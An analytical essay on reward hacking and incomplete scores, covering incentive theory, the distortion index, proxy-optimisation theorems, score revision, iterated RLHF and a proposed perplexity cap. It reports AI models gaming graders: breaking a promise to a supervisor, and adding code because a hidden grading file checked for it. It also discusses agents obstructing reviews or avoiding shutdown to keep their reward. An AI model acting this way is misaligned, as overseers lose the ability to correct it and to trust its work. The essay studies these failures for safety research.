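Studying is the best use of effort when w is between 1/3 and 2/3, because neither 3w nor 3(1 − w) is then above 2. At either end of that range, studying ties with a shortcut. If a teacher puts 80% of the weight on the test, cheating is worth 2.4 per unit of effort and studying is still worth 2, so the student cheats. Shortcuts raise individual grades faster than studying does, but studying wins under balanced weights because it raises both grades.

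A coding agent might face a similar choice if its score combines automated tests with a reviewer's rating. It can write special cases that pass the tests, write a misleading summary for the reviewer, or write working code, which helps with both.

### The substitution test

The student needs 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying to match the grades from one unit of studying. That adds up to 4/3 units, more than the studying it replaces. If studying adds only 1 to each grade, the student needs just 1/3 of a unit of each shortcut, which leaves 1/3 of a unit for raising the grades further. In that case, no monotone score can induce the student to study, however complicated its formula.

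The general test is to find the least total effort, spent on any mix of actions, that produces at least as much of every feature as one unit of effort on the desired action. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this number κ. It is never above 1, because the mix can be the desired action itself. If κ is below 1, the agent can switch to a mix that takes less effort, keep every feature at least as high, and have effort left over, so the desired action is never optimal.

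Minimising the effort needed for a substitute is a linear programming problem. Its companion problem, called the dual, is to choose non-negative weights that maximise what the desired action earns per unit of effort, while no action earns more than 1 per unit. By the duality theorem, the two problems have the same optimal value. So if κ equals 1, there are weights under which the desired action earns 1 per unit of effort and no action earns more.

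In the first version of the classroom, weights of 1/4 and 1/4 achieve this, since studying earns 1 and each shortcut earns 3/4. In the second version, a weight above 1/3 would make a shortcut earn more than 1, so studying earns at most 2/3, which is also κ. With diminishing returns, the calculation uses the slope of each curve at the desired division of effort. Each slope multiplies both sides of its constraint and cancels, so κ stays the same, although the right weights may change.

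The theorem is consistent with the case of agent B, which maximin selects but no weighted sum can. Effort in the theorem's model is divisible and never has increasing returns, so the Pareto front has no dents and weighted sums can reach all of it. The same is true when an operator can mix A and C.

Inducing two kinds of effort at once is harder. Suppose that each unit of effort a coding agent spends on code adds 3 to its test results, each unit on documentation adds 3 to its reviewer's rating, and each unit on copying a published solution adds 2 to both. Counting only the tests induces work on code, and counting only the rating induces work on documentation. But splitting one unit evenly between code and documentation adds 1.5 to both features, and 3/4 of a unit of copying does the same, so no monotone score induces both together. Kleinberg and Raghavan use this structure to prove that finding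 the best achievable combination of many actions is NP-hard in general. (They write 2/3 instead of 3/4 in their proof, but this does not affect the result.) They also give two weightings that each induce only desired actions but whose average does not, so an evaluator cannot always compromise between two good weightings.

### One known agent

The theorem concerns a single agent that optimises perfectly, and an evaluator who knows what each kind of effort achieves. The evaluator needs that knowledge to choose the right weights. If the student gets better at both shortcuts, so that each adds 3.9 per unit instead of 3, the safe range for w shrinks to between about 0.49 and 0.51. If each adds more than 4, there is no safe range. Similarly, a score that steers one version of an AI agent well may fail with the next version, and developers often learn of an exploit only after an agent has used it.

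Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the economist Gabriel Carroll, who found in 2015 that linear contracts are optimal in a related setting even when an employer knows only part of what a worker can do. But Carroll's contracts give the worker a share of the output that the employer values. An evaluator who has only a proxy for that output can't offer such a contract.

Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open what happens with a group of agents who differ from one another. A variation on the classroom example shows that their theorem does not carry over unchanged to such a group. As before, each unit of effort spent studying adds 2 to each grade, for both students. The first student gains 5 per unit of effort from cheating on the test and 2.5 from copying homework, while the second gains 2.5 from cheating and 5 from copying. The first student studies only if w, the test's share of the total weight, is between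 0.2 and 0.4, and the second only if it is between 0.6 and 0.8, so no weighted sum makes both study.

If the final grade is the lower of the two grades, both students study. Studying raises that grade by 2 per unit of effort, while the best mix of cheating and copying raises it by only 1.67. Adding a hundredth of the two grades' sum makes this rule monotone in the paper's sense and changes neither student's choice. A developer who trains one model can fit the weights to that model, but a public leaderboard applies the same weights to agents with very different shortcuts.

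### Work that the score does not measure

If an action raises no measured feature, the agent can drop it, put no effort in its place, and keep the same score. The action's κ is 0, so no monotone score can induce the agent to take it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this problem in 1991, in a model of workers with several tasks.

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employer sees a noisy measure of each task and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each measure. The worker dislikes risk, and the burden of the work depends on the effort spent on all the tasks together. When more effort on one task makes additional effort on another more burdensome, a higher rate for the first draws effort away from the second. In their best-known example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not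 measure.

Paying no bonus can be best. Suppose a worker is content to work 40 hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how they divide the time between two tasks, only one of which is measured. They will divide it as the employer asks. Even a small bonus for the measured task gives them a reason to spend all 40 hours on it. Holmström and Milgrom show that if the other task is essential, a fixed wage is best, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

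This remedy depends on the worker having some reason to do the job without a bonus. The student in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model has none, because the student cares only about the grade. A language model is somewhere in between, because it has many habits from earlier training when a developer starts training it on a particular score. Training it less intensively on an incomplete score may preserve more of those habits.

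### The distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's approach to AI agents. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of an agent's work has at least two features.
- The evaluation covers K features, fewer than the N that matter.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's resources, such as computing time, are finite.
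- With T tools, the number of features that matter is at least T + sT(T − 1)/2, where s is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact.

Let vᵢ be how much the evaluator values feature i and rᵢ its weight in the score. Wang and Huang assume that the agent divides its effort as if each measured feature had an effective weight of λrᵢ + (1 − λ)vᵢ and each unmeasured one had (1 − λ)vᵢ. The number λ, between 0 and 1, says how strongly the score drives the agent, compared with the evaluator's own values. The distortion index of a feature is its effective weight divided by vᵢ:

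Dᵢ = λrᵢ/vᵢ + 1 − λ for a measured feature

Dᵢ = 1 − λ for an unmeasured one

Unmeasured features always have the lowest index. Wang and Huang prove that, with diminishing returns, these features never get more effort than the evaluator would want, and the overall result is worse than the best possible. For example, they suggest that a reward model trained on human ratings may give too much weight to pleasing the user and too little to accuracy, in which case the index predicts that the agent will flatter the user.

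For example, suppose two features have equal value but only one is measured, its weight in the score is 1, and λ is 0.5. The indices are then 1 and 0.5. If each feature's value is the square root of the effort spent on it, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight. The measured feature therefore gets 80% of the effort instead of the optimal 50%, and total value is 5.1% below its maximum.

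Predicting where effort will go requires comparing a feature's index with the indices of the other features. Wang and Huang also state that a measured feature gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1, which is wrong. For example, if the score's weight on the measured feature falls to 0.8, its index is 0.9, yet it still gets 76% of the effort. The indices also can't be used to predict which unmeasured feature will suffer most from neglect, since all unmeasured features have the same index.

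The paper calls reward hacking a structural inevitability, but that conclusion depends on its assumption that each feature needs separate effort. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on a measured feature can also help an unmeasured one, but argue that some neglect remains as long as the correlation is imperfect. The classroom is a counterexample. The teacher wants the student to learn but measures only grades, which the student can also raise by cheating. Balanced weights give the student no reason to cheat, so they spend all their effort on studying and learn as much as they can.

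### Does gaming get worse as agents get more tools?

Wang and Huang's second proposition concerns agents with many tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools have at least 55 features that matter and 100 tools have at least 5,050. A developer who evaluates five features per tool covers at most 91% of them in the first case and 10% in the second. As the number of tools grows, the share covered falls towards zero if the number of features evaluated grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

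That part of the proof is correct. The proposition's further claim, that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage, rests on the first proposition. But the first proposition shows only that there is some loss whenever coverage is incomplete, not that the loss grows as coverage falls. In the square-root example, the loss can shrink as coverage falls. With one measured feature out of 100 instead of one out of two, and nothing else changed, it drops from 5.1% to 0.5%. The 99 unmeasured features all have the same index, so the agent divides its effort correctly among them, and the single measured feature takes only 3.9% of the effort when it should take 1%.

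The loss does grow if the score influences the agent more strongly as the number of features increases. For example, if the measured feature's weight equals the number of features, the loss is 10.6% with two features and 80% with 100. The paper's claim that hacking increases "without bound" therefore needs a further assumption about how strongly the score influences the agent.

The condition on spending is also an assumption. Wang and Huang support it by arguing that adding a tool takes a roughly constant amount of work, while testing it with every existing tool takes more work each time. Full coverage therefore requires spending that grows with the square of the number of tools. They consider this unsustainable and say that no deployed system has done it, but they give no spending data.

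The number of features that matter need not grow quadratically, because some tools, such as a calendar tool and a protein-folding tool, may never interact. If each tool interacts with six others, 100 tools have 400 features that matter, and the same budget of five per tool covers all of them. Wang and Huang rule out the case in which no tools interact, because combining tools would then be pointless, but combining them can still be useful when each one interacts with only a few others. Evaluating each feature may also take fewer resources if AI systems write and run the tests.

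A developer could also score whole tasks, which exercise many combinations of tools at once. How well such a score steers an agent depends on whether each feature affects it by the right amount. Wang and Huang object that a single overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and so leaves almost everything uncontrolled. But a sum that weights every feature at its true value is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would do exactly what the evaluator wants. Someone who grades whole tasks will miss some features, and an overall score is a poor guide to what went wrong, but neither problem is caused by using a single number.

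The practical warning is still reasonable. Where tools interact widely, a developer who doubles both the number of tools and the number of tests will leave more unmeasured. Wang and Huang propose checking this by giving the same model larger sets of tools and measuring quality on features outside the score, but they report no such experiment.

They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will spend effort making its work harder to evaluate. The score could then stop covering features it used to measure.

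### Do models work towards their graders?

These models all assume that an agent responds to its score. But training could produce high-scoring behaviour without the AI model representing its grader, the process that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models act on beliefs about what a grader rewards.

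A model that follows its developer's intentions behaves the same as one that follows its grader whenever the two agree, so the difference is hard to observe directly. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents in which the two disagree. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Instilling these beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt makes the model less likely to dismiss them or recognise a test.

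The copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models came from different points in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Point in training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
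| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model followed the grader much more strongly. It broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so most of the difference comes from how far that rate fell when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. In the earlier model, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general.

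A second test used choices with no moral content, such as whether to use double or single quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed little. This suggests that the models became more sensitive to graders in particular, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

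Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model, after training that taught it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results do not show how often released models behave this way, because the o3 versions had no safety training and most of the evidence comes from one training run. Models can also game the test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. But the results make it more reasonable to treat a model, at least after long training on scores, as something like Kleinberg and Raghavan's student.

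They also weaken the case for keeping a score secret. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that secrecy is a robust defence against human agents, because people can learn about a rule from its decisions. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that found a hidden grading file in its workspace and added unrelated code because the file checked for it.

Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to increase grader-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that works in many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) uses a mathematical framework to reach a similar prediction, that more varied training with the same computing power favours such general strategies.

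### Capping AI by one number

Developers respond to measurements as well. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to call for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under their proposal, AI companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

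Eight days earlier, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) had proposed a way to measure the steps. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick each token from four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that OpenAI calculated its figures on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99.

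Perplexity has continued to track progress after many benchmarks became too easy. A limit on perplexity would also catch gains in computing efficiency that a limit on computing power would miss, if those gains made the model better at prediction. But perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text, and doesn't include the reinforcement learning that follows.

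In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's December reply, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap slightly beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

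In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much capping perplexity might slow progress, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If that pattern held for the leading companies, a cap would cut the speed of progress roughly in half, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75% of the current speed. Ivanov says that halving the speed would be better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount.

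However, those models came out when there was no cap, and Ivanov acknowledges that the estimate of 6.9 points a year may not hold under one. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, a cap would restrict the measured activity, pretraining, and leave developers free to move money and staff to the unmeasured one, reinforcement learning. Progress at a fixed perplexity could then be faster than estimated, or slower if reinforcement learning runs into diminishing returns without better pretrained models. If developers did shift towards reinforcement learning, they would rely more on the stage of training in which Højmark and colleagues found that models increasingly sided with their graders.

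A developer could also raise a model's measured perplexity without making it less capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Even without cheating, results from different companies are hard to compare, because models divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Ivanov's calculations adjusted for the differences in tokens and gave similar answers on code, web pages and other text, so making results comparable may be easier than preventing deliberate manipulation.

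The two companies disagree less than their dispute over one number suggests. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki proposes limits based on loss "and other measurements". Each limit would stay in force until developers could understand and monitor their models well enough to pass it. A second limit on tested capability would cover gains from reinforcement learning as well as from pretraining. But it would favour developers whose models score low, as the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks do, so outsiders would need a way to check that a low score was genuine.

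## When does revising the score do better than fixing it?

An evaluator can let an agent raise a simple score for a while, look at the results, and change the score before the next stage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) uses a mathematical model to compare this approach with keeping the score fixed. Under some conditions, a fixed score that leaves out something important leads to unlimited losses, while revising the score at each stage leads to the best possible result, even though each version is just as incomplete.

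### An agent with an incomplete score

In the model, each state of the world s has L attributes, which are the things the evaluator cares about, whether or not anyone measures them. The value of a state, U(s), rises with each attribute. Resources are limited by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute, so once the resources run out, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

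The score omits some of the L attributes because the evaluator cannot put everything into it. The agent changes the world step by step until the score is as high as the resources allow. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the score includes. The same mechanism appears in Holmström and Milgrom's model, where a bonus for one task draws effort away from another.

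Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

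Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with the attributes in that order, and raises the first two equally by lowering the last two.

| State | Score (first two) | Total value (all four) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the incomplete score also raises total value, which peaks at 20. By the time the score reaches 14, total value has fallen back to where it started. It then falls another 1.86 points as the score rises by its last 0.14. The loss stops there because the attributes cannot go below zero.

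### When can the loss grow without limit?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem says when the loss has no such limit. Choose any level of value u, however low. An agent that keeps raising an incomplete score will end up at or below u if two conditions hold:

- Going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible to achieve or worse than u. Formally, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u form a compact set, which means closed and bounded. This has to hold for every u.
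- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, where "far enough" depends on u.

The theorem applies whichever attributes the score covers and whatever route the agent takes. The proof starts with the set of achievable states worth at least u. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest score. If an omitted attribute can go lower than it is in that state, the agent can lower it and raise the score further. The new state then scores higher than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u.

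Losses can grow without limit as y is allowed to fall further. Suppose the value is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, x + y can be at most 0, and the agent is rewarded only for x. At (0, 0), the value is −2. If y can fall to −3, the agent moves to (3, −3), where the value is −20.1. If y can fall to −5, it moves to (5, −5), where the value is −148.4.

The first condition usually holds when returns diminish, because each further gain in a rewarded attribute adds less value and eventually no longer makes up for the losses in other attributes. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example where the condition fails. Value is x + 2y, x + y can be at most 5, and the score rewards only y. Moving a unit from x to y loses 1 and gains 2, so optimizing the incomplete score keeps increasing value.

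Neth also argues that the theorem does not quite explain why incomplete scores do harm in practice. It describes what would happen if an omitted attribute could fall far enough, but sometimes it can't. If the recommender starts at (1, 1, 3, 3), with most of its resources unused, optimizing the same score raises total value from 8 to 14.1. The first condition also excludes any measure of value with a lower bound, although adding a lower bound need not change how the evaluator ranks states.

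Neth proposes a condition that depends only on how states are ranked. Suppose some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Then maximising the score must eventually make things worse than they are today. This condition is easier to check than compactness, but it is stricter than necessary. In the recommender example, a state with no community well-being can be worth up to 17.3, more than the starting value of 16, so the condition fails for that attribute, and it fails for diversity in the same way. Value still ends lower than it started, at 14.1, because the agent drives both omitted attributes to zero.

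### Would a complete list of attributes be enough?

If omissions are the problem, an evaluator could try to list everything and accept some error in the weights. The table shows where the recommender ends up under several fixed weighted sums.

| Weights on the four attributes | Final state | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| 10, 10, 1, 1 | (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70) | 15.5 |
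| 2, 2, 1, 1 | (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16) | 19.0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| 100, 1, 1, 1 | (10.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 10.3 |

Weights that are wrong by a factor of two lose only 5% of the value here. But the score in the last row, which covers every attribute, does worse than the one in the first row, which omits two. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. For every state on the Pareto front, some score that rises with every attribute makes that state the agent's final choice. The worst case for a complete score is therefore the worst state on the front, which in the recommender example is a state such as (10, 0, 0, 0), worth 10. A complete score can't lead to (0, 0, 0, 0), because it keeps the agent on the front.

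Cross and colleagues also consider tests that guarantee a score differs noticeably from the evaluator's values in only a tiny fraction of possible states. However small that fraction is, some score passes the test and is still highest at the worst state, because it can match the evaluator's values almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at that state. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches. It agrees with its operators about three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash.

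This proves that such scores exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike is unnatural. A related post, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, points out that a stricter test would exclude the worst cases. If the score is never wrong by more than α, the highest-scoring state is within 2α of the best possible value, because the score can overrate the chosen state by at most α and underrate the best one by at most α. The post calls such a guarantee infeasible because a tester would have to rule out a large error in every state.

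A small error can also do damage without any strange spike. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study scores that reward a step towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Their agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state worth 0. To reach a goal worth M, it must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1. After reaching the goal, it returns to the ordinary state.

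Suppose M is 20 and each attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds one time in 100. An agent that keeps pursuing the goal earns 0.19 per step on average. Now suppose the score gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1. Pursuing the goal then scores 0.21 per step on average, but staying in the intermediate state scores 1. The agent stays there, and the evaluator gets −1 at every step, the worst possible average. The error matters so much because the agent can rarely return to the goal but can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues cite a video game in which an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

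*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on the information a fixed score needs before a very capable agent can maximise it safely. The bound applies to scores that depend only on outcomes. Such a score has to identify safe outcomes for many different circumstances, because no single outcome is sure to be attainable. The bound is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the other grows as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be attainable.

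They conclude that the amount is prohibitive, since describing one outcome might take terabytes and the score might need millions or billions of them. That conclusion depends on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose that, in the simplest version of their model, one outcome in 1,000 is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the evaluator wants at least an even chance of a safe result. The bound is then about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, much less than an ordinary training data set. The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about others. An extension allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but it still assumes that learning about one group reveals nothing about other groups.

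The same paper also proves that, however little information the score can contain, an agent that optimises some such score to a limited degree does better than one that knows nothing about its surroundings or the evaluator's goals. Likewise, the recommender's score helps until the state reaches (5, 5, 5, 5). The remaining problem is knowing when to stop optimising the score or change it. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating it continually, but leave the conditions under which this prevents catastrophe to future work.

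### When should the score change?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer this question with a quantity they call sensitivity. The sensitivity of attribute i is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the value of a small increase in it, divided by the resources needed to produce that increase. Moving resources from an attribute with low sensitivity to one with high sensitivity raises total value.

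In the recommender example, an extra unit of any attribute is worth 1 and uses resources at a rate of 2sᵢ, so the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to reward the first two. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1. Beyond that point the order reverses, and the same score moves resources in the wrong direction.

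The score should therefore change when the sensitivities become equal. Here no state is better than (5, 5, 5, 5), so the designers should stop the agent. If they are late and find the system at (7, 7, 1, 1), they should reward diversity and well-being until it returns to (5, 5, 5, 5).

### What can revision guarantee?

Suppose the evaluator reviews the state at regular intervals and can keep the score, replace it or switch the agent off each time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this doesn't guarantee a gain in total value if the agent may be wasteful. An agent could raise revenue by 0.01 while diversity falls from 7 to 0. Its score would go up, but total value would drop from 16 to about 9. Since this could happen before the first review, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the agent off immediately, which also rules out any gain.

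They therefore consider an efficient agent, which lowers an attribute omitted from the score only as much as is necessary to raise the score. If the score covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any increase in it raises total value, as long as the state stays close enough to where it began. An evaluator can repeat this step many times by updating the score at each review.

The guarantee can stop holding before value reaches its maximum. Suppose the score can cover two attributes and the state is (3, 3, 3, 8.54), worth 17.5. The first three attributes are equally sensitive, so no two stand out. If the designers reward the first two, an efficient agent might take resources from the third instead of the fourth. At worst, the state would become (3.67, 3.67, 0, 8.54), worth 15.9.

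An agent could also leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any increase in the score is then an increase in total value. But at (1, 1, 7, 7) the resources are already in use, so an agent that isn't allowed to change diversity or well-being can't improve revenue and engagement.

Combining this restriction with revision solves both problems. At each stage, the score covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, and the agent leaves the others unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state. The table shows the process from a new starting point, (1, 3, 3, 9).

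| Stage | Attributes in the score | State at the end | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | (1, 3, 3, 9) | 16 |
| 1 | Revenue, well-being | (6.40, 3, 3, 6.40) | 18.8 |
| 2 | Revenue, engagement | (5, 5, 3, 6.40) | 19.4 |
| 3 | Diversity, well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

No score in the table covers more than two attributes, but together they reach the same state as a score that covers all four.

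### How realistic are the conditions?

Revising a score helps only if the score leaves out an attribute that matters or gets the trade-offs wrong. These flaws are common, as in the coding indices that give cost no weight. But if a task has a short, complete list of requirements and the evaluator can defend the weights, a fixed score does as well with less work.

Diminishing returns are also common but not universal. The proofs about revision assume them, meaning that further gains in an attribute never become more valuable or easier to achieve. Suppose instead that value is x² + 2y² and x + y is at most 10, so that specialising in one attribute gives the most value. At (8, 2), the sensitivity of value to x is 16 and to y is 8. An evaluator who always rewards the attribute with the higher sensitivity will lead the agent from there to (10, 0), worth 100, and never discover (0, 10), worth 200.

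The designers must also review the agent often enough to keep up with it. Suppose the recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and raises each rewarded attribute by 1 a day. With daily reviews, the designers catch it on day 4, when value peaks at 20. If they first review it on day 5, value has fallen to 19.5, and by day 7 it has fallen to 14.1. If the agent works twice as fast, they need to review it twice as often to catch the same changes. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with fixed weights, accuracy fell by almost two thirds in five training steps.

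The timing of reviews matters even more when damage is permanent. In the model, the agent can undo any change, so a late review loses only the value missed in the meantime. A real platform may not be able to win back users who left because the community became unpleasant.

The hardest condition to meet is that the evaluator can observe the whole state. To choose the right attributes at each review, they need to know which attributes, including those that are hard to measure, have the highest and lowest sensitivities. Two of the three scores in the last table include well-being, which the designers originally left out because they couldn't measure it. Neth objects that someone who could measure every attribute would have little reason to use an incomplete score.

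Revision partly answers this objection, because some measurements that are too slow or expensive to make after every action can still be made at a review. A platform can't survey its users after each recommendation, but it could survey a sample of them every few months. Revision can't help with attributes that nobody can measure even occasionally, and the agent still needs some usable signal for whatever the new score rewards.

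Neth also considers a rule that needs much less information, only a sense of whether value is going up or down. The evaluator stops the agent when value starts to fall, then looks for a better score. In the recommender example, designers who check daily would notice the first decline on day 5 and stop at 19.5, without calculating any sensitivities. The rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, because value may fall from the start.

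An evaluator who waits for a decline before intervening can also miss errors that slow an agent's improvement without making it worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes such a case in the training of language models. Suppose a model's answers score 0.3 on average, the best answer scores 0.9, and a bad answer is mistakenly given 0.6. Training can still favour the bad answer because it beats the average. Progress may then stall around that answer, with no decline to prompt the evaluator to intervene.

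Finally, the agent must not obstruct the reviews. This is an assumption of the model, but an agent that plans ahead could have a reason to obstruct them. The recommender's score is 10 when its value peaks and would rise to 14.1 if nobody intervened, so an agent that cared only about its current score would gain 4.1 points by preventing the review. Højmark and colleagues' finding that models increasingly sided with their graders makes this a more practical concern, although following a grader's preferences is not the same as resisting a change to them.

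A mistake in the score might also lead an agent to avoid being switched off. In a hypothetical case from Marklund and colleagues' 2025 paper, the evaluator wants the agent to shut down, and the score gives some reward for steps toward shutting down. The agent can then keep collecting the reward by taking those steps without ever shutting down.

### Retraining a reward model

Developers already revise scores when they train language models on human feedback. They collect people's judgements of the current model's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and train the language model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this process with small models. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges, which let them compare each revised score with the standard it was meant to match.

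The revised reward models came closer to that standard, and the language model's answers improved. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds. After four rounds, every version of the process still produced some answers that the revised score overrated. Revision worked much better when the developers kept the judgements from all earlier rounds than when they used only the latest ones. Starting each round from the original language model was also reliable. Models that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes, so correcting a score doesn't always undo what an agent learned from the old one.

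These conditions favoured revision, because the simulated judge was always available and always applied the same standard. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show how revision can go wrong even when the feedback is accurate. The language model's answers determine which examples the reward model learns from next. If the language model exploits an error in the reward model, its answers cluster around that error, and retraining on them can reinforce it. In their small-scale experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what the evaluator valued.

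The two papers do not directly contradict each other, since Wolf and colleagues also found that the choice of data made a large difference. Keeping older judgements probably helps because it stops the latest answers from dominating what the reward model learns. Gauthier and colleagues instead propose penalising the language model for answers that would steer the next reward model. This prevented the collapse in simple simulations and in training a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

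## When is continued oversight worth its cost?

Reviewing an agent takes staff time and computing power, and sometimes interrupts its work. Oversight gives the evaluator information about the agent and the power to act on it. Decision theorists value information by how much it improves the choice that follows, so a review has no value if the evaluator would do the same thing whatever the result.

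### What learning the weights is worth

Suppose an operator must choose between agent A, which scores 0.9 on success and 0.2 on safety, and agent C, which scores 0.2 on success and 0.9 on safety. The weight on success will be either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, perhaps because a regulator hasn't decided how strictly to treat this kind of work.

| Choice | Score if the weight is 0.2 | Score if the weight is 0.8 | Average |
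|---|---|---|---|
| A in either case | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| C in either case | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| The better agent, chosen after learning the weight | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Learning the weight is therefore worth up to 0.21. A forecast that is right with probability p is worth 0.42(p − 0.5), which is 0.126 at 80% accuracy and nothing at 50%. Information is worth less to someone who is already fairly sure. If the weight is 90% likely to be 0.8, choosing A at once averages 0.718, and learning the weight adds only 0.042. If the two possible weights are 0.6 and 0.8, A wins at both, so learning the weight adds nothing.

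The operator must also be able to change the choice. Suppose they start with A and lose k in value by replacing it with C. If k is below 0.42, they will switch only if the weight turns out to be 0.2, so learning the weight is worth ½(0.42 − k), or 0.16 when k is 0.1. If k is 0.42 or more, learning the weight is worth nothing because they would not switch.

If evaluators will learn nothing more, or cannot change their choice, they can simply score each agent with the average weights. A weighted sum is linear in its weights, so an agent's expected score under uncertain weights equals its score at the average weights. Here the average weight on success is 0.5, which gives A and C 0.55 each. Uncertainty about the weights therefore doesn't justify oversight by itself.

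### What might change?

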